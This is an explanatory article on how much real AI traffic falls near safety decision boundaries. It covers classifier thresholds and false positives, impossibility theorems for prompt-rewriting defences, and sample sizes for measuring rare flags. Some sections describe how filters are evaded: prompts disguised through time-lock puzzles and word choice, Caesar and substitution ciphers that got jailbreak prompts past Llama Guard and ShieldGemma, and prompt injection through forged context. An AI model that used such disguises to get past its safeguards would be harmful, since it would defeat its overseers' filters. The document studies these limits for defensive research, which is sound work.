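# How much real AI traffic falls near safety decision boundaries

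## What it means for a request to be near a safety boundary

An AI service such as a chatbot or coding agent may answer a request, refuse it, or pass it to a weaker model. Its safety boundary is the line between the requests it would answer and those it would refuse or pass on. Production traffic, meaning the requests that real users and programs send to a deployed service, may fall mostly far from this boundary or mostly close to it. The difference matters to users, whose harmless questions are sometimes blocked, and to the developers who choose where the boundary lies. The difference also matters because several theorems show that certain defences must fail at or near the boundary, and if hardly any traffic falls there, ordinary users will rarely encounter those failures.

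Counting such requests requires a definition of "near", and the definitions in use pick out different requests.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a question about growing bacteria. An input classifier screens the question first. This is a type of safety classifier, an automated system that scores how likely a request or conversation is to be harmful. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's biology safeguards describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that check for safeguarded biology tasks and harmful output. If one flags the request, the service sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Answering a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing it is called a fallback. If no classifier flags the request, Fable 5 answers or refuses based on its training.

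An output classifier then checks the answer, in some designs while the model is still writing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes one such design. After each sentence, the classifier reads the request and the answer so far, computes a probability of harm, and stops the answer if that probability reaches a set threshold. In Na's test, the median stop came 7% of the way into a harmful answer. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier also cut off 28.5% of benign answers.

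These stages are hard to tell apart from outside. According to Anthropic's billing guide for developers, a classifier block and a refusal by the model itself return the same stop reason, and a separate field names the classifier. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used such metadata to separate them on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. For Opus 5, the provider's classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790. Two of the other five models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had no classifier blocks. Most of these test sets exist to provoke refusals, so the counts don't measure how often either occurs in real traffic. They do show that one service can have two boundaries that stop similar numbers of prompts, and a request may be close to one and far from the other.

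### Scores, thresholds and errors

A safety classifier typically gives each request x a score s(x) between 0 and 1. The threshold t is the score at which it acts, for example by blocking. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it passes. Invented counts for 10,000 requests show how the two relate:

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier passes | Total |
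|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless | 100 (false positives) | 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is 100 out of 9,950, or about 1%. The miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The flag rate, the fraction of traffic the classifier acts on, is 1.4%. Although the false-positive rate is low, 100 of the 140 blocks are mistakes, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1.

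*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the same two error rates for a range of models on seven test sets. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. About half of the test items were harmful, so these results don't show how often the models would flag real traffic.

Safety classifiers can make mistakes on requests that are easy to judge. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's classifiers of the time with a language model's ratings of real Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers had flagged résumé advice, which few people would find hard to judge, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a false negative doesn't always lead to harm, because the model may still refuse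 the request.

### Three tests that pick out different requests

A request can be near the boundary because its score is close to the threshold, because people disagree about the right decision, or because the system's decision changes when someone rewords the request or sends it again. Each invented request below meets only one of these criteria. The threshold is 0.50, the ten reviewers apply the same written policy, and the last column covers twenty trials, some reworded and some repeated exactly.

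| Request | Score | Ten reviewers | Twenty trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which cleaning products give off poisonous gas if I mix them by accident?" | 0.49 | All would answer | Score stays between 0.47 and 0.49; the service always answers |
| "For my novel: how does a jealous man find out where his ex-wife has moved?" | 0.06 | Five would answer, five would refuse | Score stays below 0.10; the service always answers |
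| "How do I make sure the orphaned children are killed when the parent dies?" (a programmer, about computer processes) | 0.03 | All would answer | Score stays below 0.05; the model answers 14 times and refuses 6 times |

The cleaning question is near the boundary only by its score. This kind of nearness depends on the classifier and its threshold, and it is useful because classifiers tend to make more mistakes when their scores are uncertain. When Na's classifier handed off the half of its cases with the least confident scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. But a developer can also set the threshold among requests that few people would find hard to judge. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that it deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

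The novelist's question is borderline because informed people applying the same policy disagree about it, whatever score a classifier gives. Not every disagreement between labellers makes a request borderline. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), whose examples come from language models acting as labellers, separates operational failures from ambiguity in the policy and from differences in values. Operational failures are mistakes that better instructions would remove, such as judging the prompt when the task was to judge the response. A case can also look borderline only because information is missing. *AgentAuditor* (2025) had experts mark a record of an AI agent's behaviour as ambiguous if the potential harm was minor or speculative, if risk tolerance could reasonably differ, or if the log ended before the outcome. In that last case, a longer log might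 have settled the matter.

Experts still disagree. The board-certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), two or more people labelled each of 225 prompts, and their agreement on harmful versus harmless had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories on a four-point scale. A strong classifier had misclassified these prompts, so agreement on ordinary traffic is probably much higher.

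The programmer's question is near the boundary only in that the decision is unstable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under twenty random seeds and sampling settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial answer and full answer. The average fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which other label the partial answers were merged into, and some of the remaining changes are noise from the labelling model. Jordan's figures for production models are lower. Of the benign prompts that a model had refused once, 1.9% to 15.0% were sometimes answered and sometimes refused over four more attempts. Jordan treats these figures as orders of magnitude only, because they rise to between 22% and 35% under a looser counting rule.

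Rewording a text can change a classifier's decision even when the original score is far from the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on model responses rather than user requests. They scored responses and paraphrases of them with six open classifiers, all with a threshold of 0.5. Among responses that first scored between 0.25 and 0.75, at least one paraphrase flipped the label in 24% to 83% of cases, depending on the classifier. The figure was below 1% for responses first scored as confidently safe, but 36% to 75% for those first scored as confidently unsafe. Several percentages in the confidently unsafe group are round (50, 60, 75), which suggests that it contained few responses, so the exact values deserve little weight.

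### The band share

Score closeness is the easiest of the three to turn into a number. The band is the set of requests whose score lies within a distance e of the threshold, and the band share is the fraction of production traffic inside it:

m(e) = P(|s(X) − t| ≤ e)

X is a request drawn at random from the traffic. Suppose ten invented requests have the scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.17, 0.38, 0.46, 0.53 and 0.91. With a threshold of 0.50, the classifier blocks the last two. With e = 0.05, the band contains the scores 0.46 and 0.53, so m is 2/10. Widening e to 0.15 adds 0.38, and widening it to 0.35 adds 0.17. The share never falls as e grows, and it reaches 10/10 at e = 0.49.

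The difficulty is that the numbers on the score scale are partly arbitrary. Developers often apply temperature scaling, which makes a classifier's probabilities match its observed accuracy better. The method turns each score into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), divides by a constant T, and turns the result back into a score. With T = 3 the ten scores become roughly 0.18, 0.21, 0.21, 0.26, 0.30, 0.37, 0.46, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.68. The order has not changed, and the classifier still blocks exactly the last two. The band share has changed a good deal:

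| e | m(e), original scores | m(e), rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2/10 | 3/10 |
| 0.15 | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| 0.25 | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| 0.35 | 4/10 | 10/10 |

Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 don't change, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and dividing log-odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign. For any other threshold t, the developer must rescale t with the same formula to keep the decisions unchanged. Any strictly increasing transformation also preserves decisions if it is applied to both the scores and the threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) confirmed the effect on classifiers that detect prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input). Rescaling roughly halved the calibration error and left the false-positive rate on difficult benign inputs unchanged. T = 3 is not extreme, since Hu's best-fitting values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

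Classifiers also differ in how they spread their scores. Na examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, so its band is almost empty for any moderate e. Yet when Na had the guard reason afresh about the same text, two runs reached different verdicts in 2.5% of cases. A guard's decisions can therefore be unstable even when its band is almost empty. A band share means little without the scale of the scores, and a sensible choice of e would start from how far one request's score moves under harmless rewording.

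### The margin condition

Statistical learning theory has an older way to describe crowding at a boundary, and it avoids the rescaling problem by replacing the score with a true probability. Let h(x) be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can see of it. The same words can come from a security engineer and from a thief, so h may lie well inside the range from 0 to 1 even for a perfect classifier. The margin condition, in the form that Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, give it, requires constants C > 0 and a ≥ 0 such that, for every u > 0,

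P(0 < |h(X) − 1/2| ≤ u) ≤ C·u^a

The left side is the share of traffic in a band around the point where a request is as likely to be harmful as not. The exponent a sets how fast that share must shrink as the band narrows. With C = 1 and u = 0.1, an exponent of 3 allows at most 0.1% of traffic in the band, an exponent of 1 allows 10%, and an exponent of 1/2 allows 32%. An exponent of 0 places no limit on the share. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains that as the exponent grows without limit, the probability stays away from the boundary for almost all inputs, while a small exponent lets the probability level off near it. A large exponent would suit traffic in which the wording nearly always shows whether a request is harmful. A small one allows for many dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends, sent by well-meaning and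 malicious people in nearly equal numbers.

Theorists use the condition because a classifier that estimates h well goes wrong mainly where h is close to 1/2. If little traffic lies there, its error rate quickly approaches the best achievable one as training data accumulate. But the condition is an assumption about the traffic, and stating it does not measure a for a deployed AI service. It also leaves out requests with h exactly equal to 1/2. Either decision on those requests is equally likely to be wrong, so they do not affect the learning rate, but someone counting hard cases would want to include them.

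A boundary at h = 1/2 is a poor match for safety work because it is right only if both errors are equally bad. If missing a harmful request is ten times as bad as a false positive, a ratio that Hu considers, blocking is the better choice once 10h exceeds 1 − h, which happens at h = 1/11, or about 0.09. In the invented table above, 0.5% of requests are harmful, so h averages 0.005 over the traffic. At most 0.005/0.4, or 1.25%, of requests can therefore have h of at least 0.4, while up to 5.5% can have h of at least 1/11. The true shares could be far lower, but more requests can fall near a cautious developer's boundary than near 1/2.

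Each of these formulas depends on traffic through X. A classifier with a fixed threshold could have a tiny band share on a homework app and a large one on a tool for security researchers. The percentage of requests near the safety boundary therefore depends on how "near" is defined, which classifier is used, and whose traffic is measured.

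## What the impossibility results prove about the boundary

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems that place the failures of wrapper defences at the safety boundary. A wrapper defence is a function that rewrites or passes on each prompt before the model sees it, such as a small model that rephrases suspicious prompts or a program that strips hidden instructions from web pages before an AI agent reads them. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the paper's theorems, about 360 in all, so the results hold for any system that meets their assumptions. They don't establish which deployed systems meet those assumptions, or how much production traffic falls where the failures are.

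### Three properties that no defence can combine

The main theorem starts with a set X of possible prompts and a notion of which prompts are close to each other. The harm function f gives each prompt x a number f(x), which measures how far the model's behaviour on x departs from its safety policy. The defence D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x). Given a harm limit τ, a prompt x is safe if f(x) < τ, unsafe if f(x) > τ, and on the boundary if f(x) = τ.

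A developer would like D to have three properties:

- It is continuous, so nearly identical prompts receive nearly identical rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so D(x) = x for every safe prompt x.
- It is complete, so f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt x, whether or not x was safe to begin with.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no D has all three properties if f is continuous, X is connected and Hausdorff, and some prompts are safe and others unsafe. A connected space is in one piece. In a Hausdorff space, any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, so a sequence of prompts can't converge to two different prompts.

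The proof takes four steps.

1. *The safe region has an edge that it does not contain.* If f(x) is below τ, continuity keeps f below τ for all prompts close enough to x, so the safe region is open. If it also contained every prompt that safe prompts can approach, it would be closed as well, and X would fall into two separate pieces. X is connected, so some prompt z is not safe although safe prompts come arbitrarily close to it.
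2. *The harm of z is exactly τ.* Values below τ can't approach a value above τ, so f(z) ≤ τ. Since z is not safe, f(z) ≥ τ.
3. *The defence leaves z unchanged.* Take safe prompts x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on that approach z. D leaves each of them as it is, so their rewrites also approach z. By continuity the rewrites approach D(z). A sequence can't approach two different prompts, so D(z) = z.
4. *The defence is not complete.* f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ, which is not below τ.

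Step 3 as written works in any space where sequences can reach every edge point. Bhatt and colleagues state the step using closed sets, so their version also covers the other spaces.

### A worked case on a line

Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and a threshold of τ = 0.5. A defence that preserves utility must leave every point below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If the defence is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold.

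The damage can be very small. For example, a defence can leave x unchanged up to 0.5 and replace it with 1 − x above that, so 0.7 becomes 0.3 and 0.51 becomes 0.49. This defence is continuous, changes no safe prompt, and makes every unsafe prompt safe. It fails only at 0.5, where the harm equals the limit but does not exceed it.

Each assumption is necessary, as the following defences show. The first three rows follow counterexamples from the paper.

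| What is given up | Prompts and defence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Connected prompt space | Only the prompts 0 and 1 exist; D sends both to 0 | All three properties hold |
| Continuity | D(x) = x below 0.5 and D(x) = 0 from 0.5 upwards | Safe prompts are unchanged and every output is safe |
| Utility | D(x) = 0 for every x | Every output is safe, but every user gets the same answer |
| Completeness | D(x) = x | Unsafe prompts stay unsafe |

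Real prompts are finite strings of characters, so they resemble the two isolated points in the first row more than an unbroken line. Bhatt and colleagues offer two answers to this objection. One is that any finite set of measured harm values extends to a continuous f on a connected space, where the theorem applies. But the boundary prompt that the theorem guarantees may lie in a gap between real prompts. Suppose the only real prompts are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A defence that sends the last three to 0 is complete on all six. A continuous extension of it to the whole line fails at 0.5, which is not a real prompt.

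Their other answer is a separate theorem for finite sets. If a defence D preserves utility and is complete, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. Take an unsafe prompt u. D(u) is safe, so D leaves it unchanged, and both u and D(u) end up as D(u). The theorem is true, but merging prompts is hardly a failure. A defence that replaces every request for a bomb recipe with one harmless prompt is working as intended, and Bhatt and colleagues call the merging the "mechanism" by which it works. The practical drawback is that a system has to log any attacks before the defence rewrites them.

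The theorem also depends on how strict the utility condition is. It still holds if the defence may reword safe prompts but must keep their harm exactly the same. If the defence may change the harm of safe prompts by up to a small amount e, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that some boundary prompt ends up with harm of at least τ − e. A complete defence can satisfy that. On the line, let D(x) be x or 0.49, whichever is smaller. This defence is continuous, no output has harm above 0.49, and the harm of a safe prompt changes by at most 0.01. The only safe prompts it alters lie between 0.49 and 0.5. The developer gets completeness by sacrificing a thin strip of harmless prompts, much as Anthropic does with its safety margin, and the number of harmless prompts affected depends on how much traffic lies in that strip.

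### Two stronger theorems and their conditions

A single failure at an exact value would matter little, so Bhatt and colleagues prove two further theorems about larger sets of prompts. Both require limits on how fast f and D can change. The function f is L-Lipschitz if moving a prompt by a distance d changes its harm by at most L·d. The defence D is K-Lipschitz if it maps any two prompts at distance d to points at most K·d apart.

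The band theorem concerns prompts near z, the boundary prompt that the defence leaves unchanged. If x lies at distance d from z, then D(x) lies within K·d of z, so its harm lies within L·K·d of τ. In particular,

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L·K·d

With L = K = 1 and τ = 0.5, no defence can bring a prompt at distance 0.02 from z below 0.48. The defence that replaces x with 1 − x reaches this bound by turning 0.52 into 0.48.

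Bhatt and colleagues then consider the prompts whose harm lies between τ − e and τ. If f falls below τ − e somewhere, this harm band has positive volume. Every prompt in the band is safe by definition, except those with harm exactly τ, and the defence must pass the safe prompts on unchanged to preserve utility. The band is therefore not a region of failures. According to the page *Limitations & Counter-examples* on the paper's website, the theorem caps how far below the limit a defence can push nearby prompts, but doesn't stop it from pushing them below.

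The steepness theorem does produce a region of real failures, under a further condition. Let ℓ be the fastest rate at which f changes along the moves that the defence makes: the change in harm divided by the distance moved, at its largest. The defence moves x by at most (K + 1)·d, because x is at distance d from z and D(x) is within K·d of z. It can therefore lower the harm of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)·d, and every prompt with

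f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)·d

stays unsafe. Such prompts exist if f rises from z with a slope greater than ℓ(K + 1). K is at least 1, because the defence leaves safe prompts where they are. So f must rise more than twice as fast in some direction as it changes along the defence's own moves. On the line from 0 to 1, f changes at the same rate everywhere and the region is empty.

An invented example with two coordinates shows when the condition holds. Let harm be f(x, y) = 5x + y, whose steepest slope is about 5.1, and let τ = 0. Suppose the defence can lower only y, so ℓ = 1. If it lowers y by a tenth of the prompt's harm, K is about 1.2 and ℓ(K + 1) is about 2.2. This is less than the slope, so the theorem applies, and a prompt with harm 1 still has harm 0.9. If the defence instead lowers y by twice the harm, K is about 10.1 and ℓ(K + 1) is about 11.1, which exceeds the slope, so the condition fails.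 A prompt with harm 1 now has harm −1, and every unsafe prompt becomes safe. Bhatt and colleagues put the turning point at K = slope/ℓ − 1, which is 4.1 here.

The steepness theorem therefore constrains defences that react weakly. A stronger reaction requires a larger K, which allows prompts that start close together to end up far apart. Blocking is the extreme case, because it treats two almost identical prompts in opposite ways.

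### The grid experiments

Bhatt and colleagues tested the steepness theorem on maps of how real models behave. Each map is a 25-by-25 grid. One axis records how indirectly a prompt asks for unsafe content, and the other how strongly it appeals to authority or permission. A search program writes prompts, the target model answers them, and GPT-4.1 judges the harm. For gpt-3.5-turbo, 400 evaluations filled 82 of the 625 cells. With τ at 0.5, 66 of the filled cells (80%) were unsafe. This figure can't be used to estimate how often users get unsafe answers, because the prompts came from a program built to map failures.

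The headline test used the identity as its defence, D(x) = x. For this defence ℓ is 0 by convention, so the theorem predicts that every cell with f(x) > τ stays unsafe. The cells that actually stay unsafe are those with f(D(x)) > τ, which are the same cells because D(x) = x. The predicted and actual sets therefore matched, with 66 cells each, and would have matched for any model and any harm scores. Two smaller runs also matched, with 7 cells each. These tests can reveal a software bug but can't show whether a real defence fails.

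A more demanding test used a smooth defence that moved all 82 cells. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and all 3 did, along with 65 others. But Bhatt and colleagues built this defence to move prompts at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which harm falls fastest, so it barely reduces harm and a developer would have no reason to choose it.

They also tried defences that jump to another cell within a fixed number of grid steps. These are not continuous, and they did much better:

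| Largest jump, in grid steps | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 (identity) | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |

With a reach of eight steps, no unsafe cell remained. The table shows how much the impossibility depends on continuity, but it doesn't show that a usable rewriting tool would do as well, because a jump on this map swaps one prompt for another that may ask for something different. The harm scores also changed abruptly. Even the boundary cell closest to the limit had a score 0.375 away from it, a gap that Bhatt and colleagues attribute to the coarse grid.

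GPT-5-mini was the model with no unsafe region. Its highest harm score was exactly 0.50, so no cell exceeded the limit with τ at 0.5, and Bhatt and colleagues conclude that their theorems don't apply to it. That conclusion depends on the choice of limit, since 7 of the model's 14 filled cells were unsafe in a run with τ at 0.30. Even with τ at 0.5, step 1 of the proof needs only a prompt that is not safe, and harm of exactly 0.50 is enough. A boundary prompt that the defence can't change would still exist, but with no unsafe region around it. Its practical importance depends on what the model does at the limit. The website's page *The Engineering Prescription* calls the impossibility "mathematically true but operationally uninteresting" if the worst outcome there is a polite refusal.

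### Volume in prompt space and frequency of use

"Positive measure" sounds like a statement about how often something happens. In these theorems it means volume in the space of prompts. Bhatt and colleagues give a lower bound for the volume of the harm band when each prompt is a point with n coordinates. The band contains a ball of radius e/(4L) around a prompt with harm τ − e/2, so its volume is at least

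Vₙ·(e/4L)ⁿ

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For e = 0.1 and L = 1 the radius is 0.025, and the bound shrinks rapidly as n grows:

| Coordinates n | Vₙ | Lower bound on the volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3.14 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 5.26 | 0.00000005 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A steeper f makes the bound smaller. On the gpt-3.5-turbo grid the measured L was 23.63, which lowers the two-coordinate figure from 0.0020 to about 0.0000035. Language models represent text with far more than ten numbers, so for a real model the guaranteed volume is positive but practically zero. This is only a lower bound, so the true volume may be much larger. On the line from 0 to 1, for instance, the band from 0.4 to 0.5 has length 0.1, twice the guaranteed 0.05.

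Even an exact volume would not give the share of traffic, which depends on how requests are distributed. If requests to one service are spread evenly along the line, 10% of them fall in the band between 0.4 and 0.5. If requests to another service cluster towards the harmless end, with density 19(1 − x)¹⁸ and an average harm of 0.05, the share in that band is 0.6¹⁹ − 0.5¹⁹, or about 59 requests in a million. The shares differ by a factor of about 1,700, even though the prompt space, the harm function, the band and everything the theorems imply are the same in both cases.

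A region near the boundary can have a small volume and still receive many requests. Thousands of people may send the same sentence, and that sentence may lie in the region. Attackers may also target the region deliberately. The theorems assume a measure that gives every open region some weight, but real traffic consists of finitely many strings, so most regions contain none of it. Results about volume therefore can't replace a sample of requests for estimating how much traffic falls near the boundary.

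### Harm and classifier scores

Operators would also struggle to count the traffic in the harm band because deployed services don't observe f. Finding f(x) requires running the model on x and judging what it does, as GPT-4.1 did for the grids. An input classifier bases its score s(x) on the request alone.

The two numbers can be far apart. The invented question about cleaning products was harmless but scored just under the threshold. A request written in a cipher for bomb instructions may score near 0 and still lead to a harmful answer. So the band share doesn't measure how many requests have f(x) close to τ.

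Larsen and Jordan both found models that sometimes answer and sometimes refuse the same prompt, which complicates f further because f(x) has to be some kind of average. Bhatt and colleagues extend their theorem to randomised defences by using the expected harm after the defence. If that expectation varies continuously and equals f on safe prompts, it is exactly τ for some prompt. The harm at that prompt is either always τ or sometimes above it. This version also doesn't apply to a defence whose chance of rejecting a prompt jumps from one value to another.

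The theorems don't cover classifiers that block requests, because the decision to block changes abruptly even if the score changes smoothly from one request to the next. With a threshold of 0.5, a request with a score of 0.499 reaches the model and one with a score of 0.501 doesn't. Blocking also differs from D because it turns a prompt into a refusal instead of another prompt. The *Formal Framework* page on the project's website counts "a learned classifier outputting a continuous logit" among the features that make a system effectively continuous, but later lists deterministic classifiers and systems that reject prompts among those that the theorems don't cover. Both statements can be true only if the classifier's output controls a gradual rewrite instead of a yes-or-no decision.

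Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, output filters, human review, limits that adapt to the prompt, and systems whose classifiers redirect requests. These exclusions cover every stage of the Fable 5 service described earlier.

A system can fall outside the theorems and still fail. A discontinuous defence can be complete and preserve utility, but only if it identifies exactly which prompts have harm of τ or more. A real classifier has to estimate this and makes mistakes, some of which can be far from the boundary of f, as the flagged résumé advice shows.

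### Filters that have less computing time than the model

A cryptographic result gives a different reason for filters to fail, unrelated to how close a prompt is to a boundary. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied prompt filters that run much faster than the model they guard in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Developers have good reason to want such filters, since a filter as large as the model would add delay and cost.

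The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. A toy version starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. Someone who knows no shortcut must compute each result in turn: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. For very large primes and very many squarings, cryptographers believe that nobody without the two primes can skip the steps, even with many computers in parallel.

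An attacker encrypts a harmful prompt, using as the key the solution to a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Puzzle and ciphertext together look like random bits. Text generators use random bits to choose each next word, so the attacker gives these bits to a generator that imitates ordinary users, in place of truly random ones. The generator produces an ordinary-looking request, perhaps for a poem. A model built for the purpose recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and answers it. Without the solution, the filter can hardly do better than chance at telling the disguised request from an innocent one.

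The theorem implies that disguised requests fall in the band about as often as innocent ones. Checking whether a request's score lies in the band is a quick test, and a noticeable difference in rates would let that test distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. If 2% of innocent requests are in the band, about 2% of disguised requests are too. Likewise, a filter that passes 99% of innocent requests passes about 99% of disguised ones. Moving the threshold or sending the band to human reviewers would therefore not single out disguised requests.

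Unlike the Defense Trilemma, the theorem also covers ordinary traffic. Ball and colleagues treat the innocent generator as a stand-in for the prompts of a chatbot's users. On prompts from this generator, the constructed model almost always behaves exactly like the original model. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), they note that innocent prompts almost never trigger the harmful mode. This rests partly on the assumption that harmful prompts are sparse among all possible prompts, which is plausible, but they did not measure it on real users.

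The main limit on the result is that it uses an artificial model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, that for every honest model there exists a modified model that the attack works on. This does not mean that an attacker can already break any particular deployed model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports more broadly that the results should hold for any filter-based alignment system. That is right if a filter must work with any model it is paired with, but too strong as a claim about one honestly trained model.

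Ball and colleagues concede that their model may look contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves took more than 60 million dollars. They also tested existing filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and 88% after a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. ShieldGemma let through 79% and 92%. These are small filters, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, and a stronger filter could decode a Caesar cipher. The experiments support the general idea that a filter misses what it can't compute, but they don't test the undetectable disguise in the theorem. Fairoze led a related attack on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a simple substitution cipher, and told Quanta Magazine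 that his team "didn't really use any actual cryptography."

Ball and colleagues extend this second result to wrapper defences, including filters that may edit a prompt before passing it on. The attack still works if the disguise uses a hidden signal that survives the permitted edits. The extended result doesn't require the defence to be continuous or the prompt space to be connected. A further theorem covers output filters, including ones with more computing time than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise.

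### Responses and a related argument

There are few direct replies to either paper. A blog post, *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, calls the Defense Trilemma "a narrower theorem" than another recent impossibility argument. That description agrees with the scope Bhatt and colleagues give the Trilemma.

The other argument comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its context. An agent that emails a medical record to a specialist may be following its user's wishes or an attacker's forged instruction, and the message can look the same in both cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow appears legitimate. If the defender tightens the norms in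 response, the agent will refuse some legitimate flows.

This comes closer than either theorem to the problem with dual-use requests, because no computation on the text alone can separate well-meaning senders from malicious ones. How many legitimate requests a stricter rule would block depends on how common such requests are in real traffic, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue from scenarios they constructed themselves.

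## Sampling real conversations and labelling the borderline ones

To measure how much production traffic lies near a safety boundary, a researcher has to sample real requests, decide which count as near, and divide by the right total. The choice of total alone can change the answer by a factor of 40. The sample must also be much larger than most people expect, and public conversation records come from unusual groups of users.

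### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose a safety classifier flags 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. If a session contains 40 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, the share of sessions with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁴⁰ = 1.98%

For a user who sends 1,000 requests in a month, the same formula gives 39%. The same classifier on the same traffic can therefore have a flag rate of 0.05%, 2% or 39%, depending on whether the researcher counts requests, sessions or monthly users.

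The independence assumption is usually wrong, because flags cluster. Someone working on a sensitive problem tends to ask several questions about it. Chat services also commonly resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so the text that caused the first flag may cause the next one too. The table shows three ways in which 200 flags could fall on 10,000 sessions of 40 requests:

| How the flags fall | Sessions with a flag | Share of sessions |
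|---|---|---|
| One in each affected session | 200 | 2% |
| Eight in each affected session | 25 | 0.25% |
| On all 40 requests in each affected session | 5 | 0.05% |

The rate per request is 0.05% in all three cases.

Real conversations show this clustering. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) counted copies of well-known jailbreak prompts in *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI models. The most common prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, about 18 times each on average. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individual habits barely changed. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. The study didn't cover safety flags, but stable habits make it likely that the same people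 trigger flags month after month.

Users are hard to count because WildChat has no accounts, so researchers use scrambled internet addresses instead. Working with a later, larger version of the collection, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. These were about 0.2% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the total. Any rate per user from these data depends heavily on how shared addresses are removed.

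The natural unit for the band share is the request, because the classifier scores requests. A rate per user would instead measure how many people are ever blocked by mistake.

### How large the sample must be

If 0.05% of requests are hits, a random sample of 5,000 contains 2.5 hits on average. The chance of finding none is 8%, and the chance of finding five or more is 11%, so a researcher could easily report a rate of zero or at least twice the true rate. Finding none would not rule out a rate of 0.05%, because the upper 95% confidence limit for zero hits in n requests is about 3/n, which is 0.06% here.

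For rare events, precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits. With k hits, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. An estimate within 20% therefore needs 1.96/√k = 0.2, or about 96 hits. If p is the true rate, the required sample is

n = 1.96²(1 − p) / (0.2²p)

| True rate | Expected hits in 5,000 requests | Requests needed for an estimate within 20% |
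|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 50 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | 192,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 960,000 |

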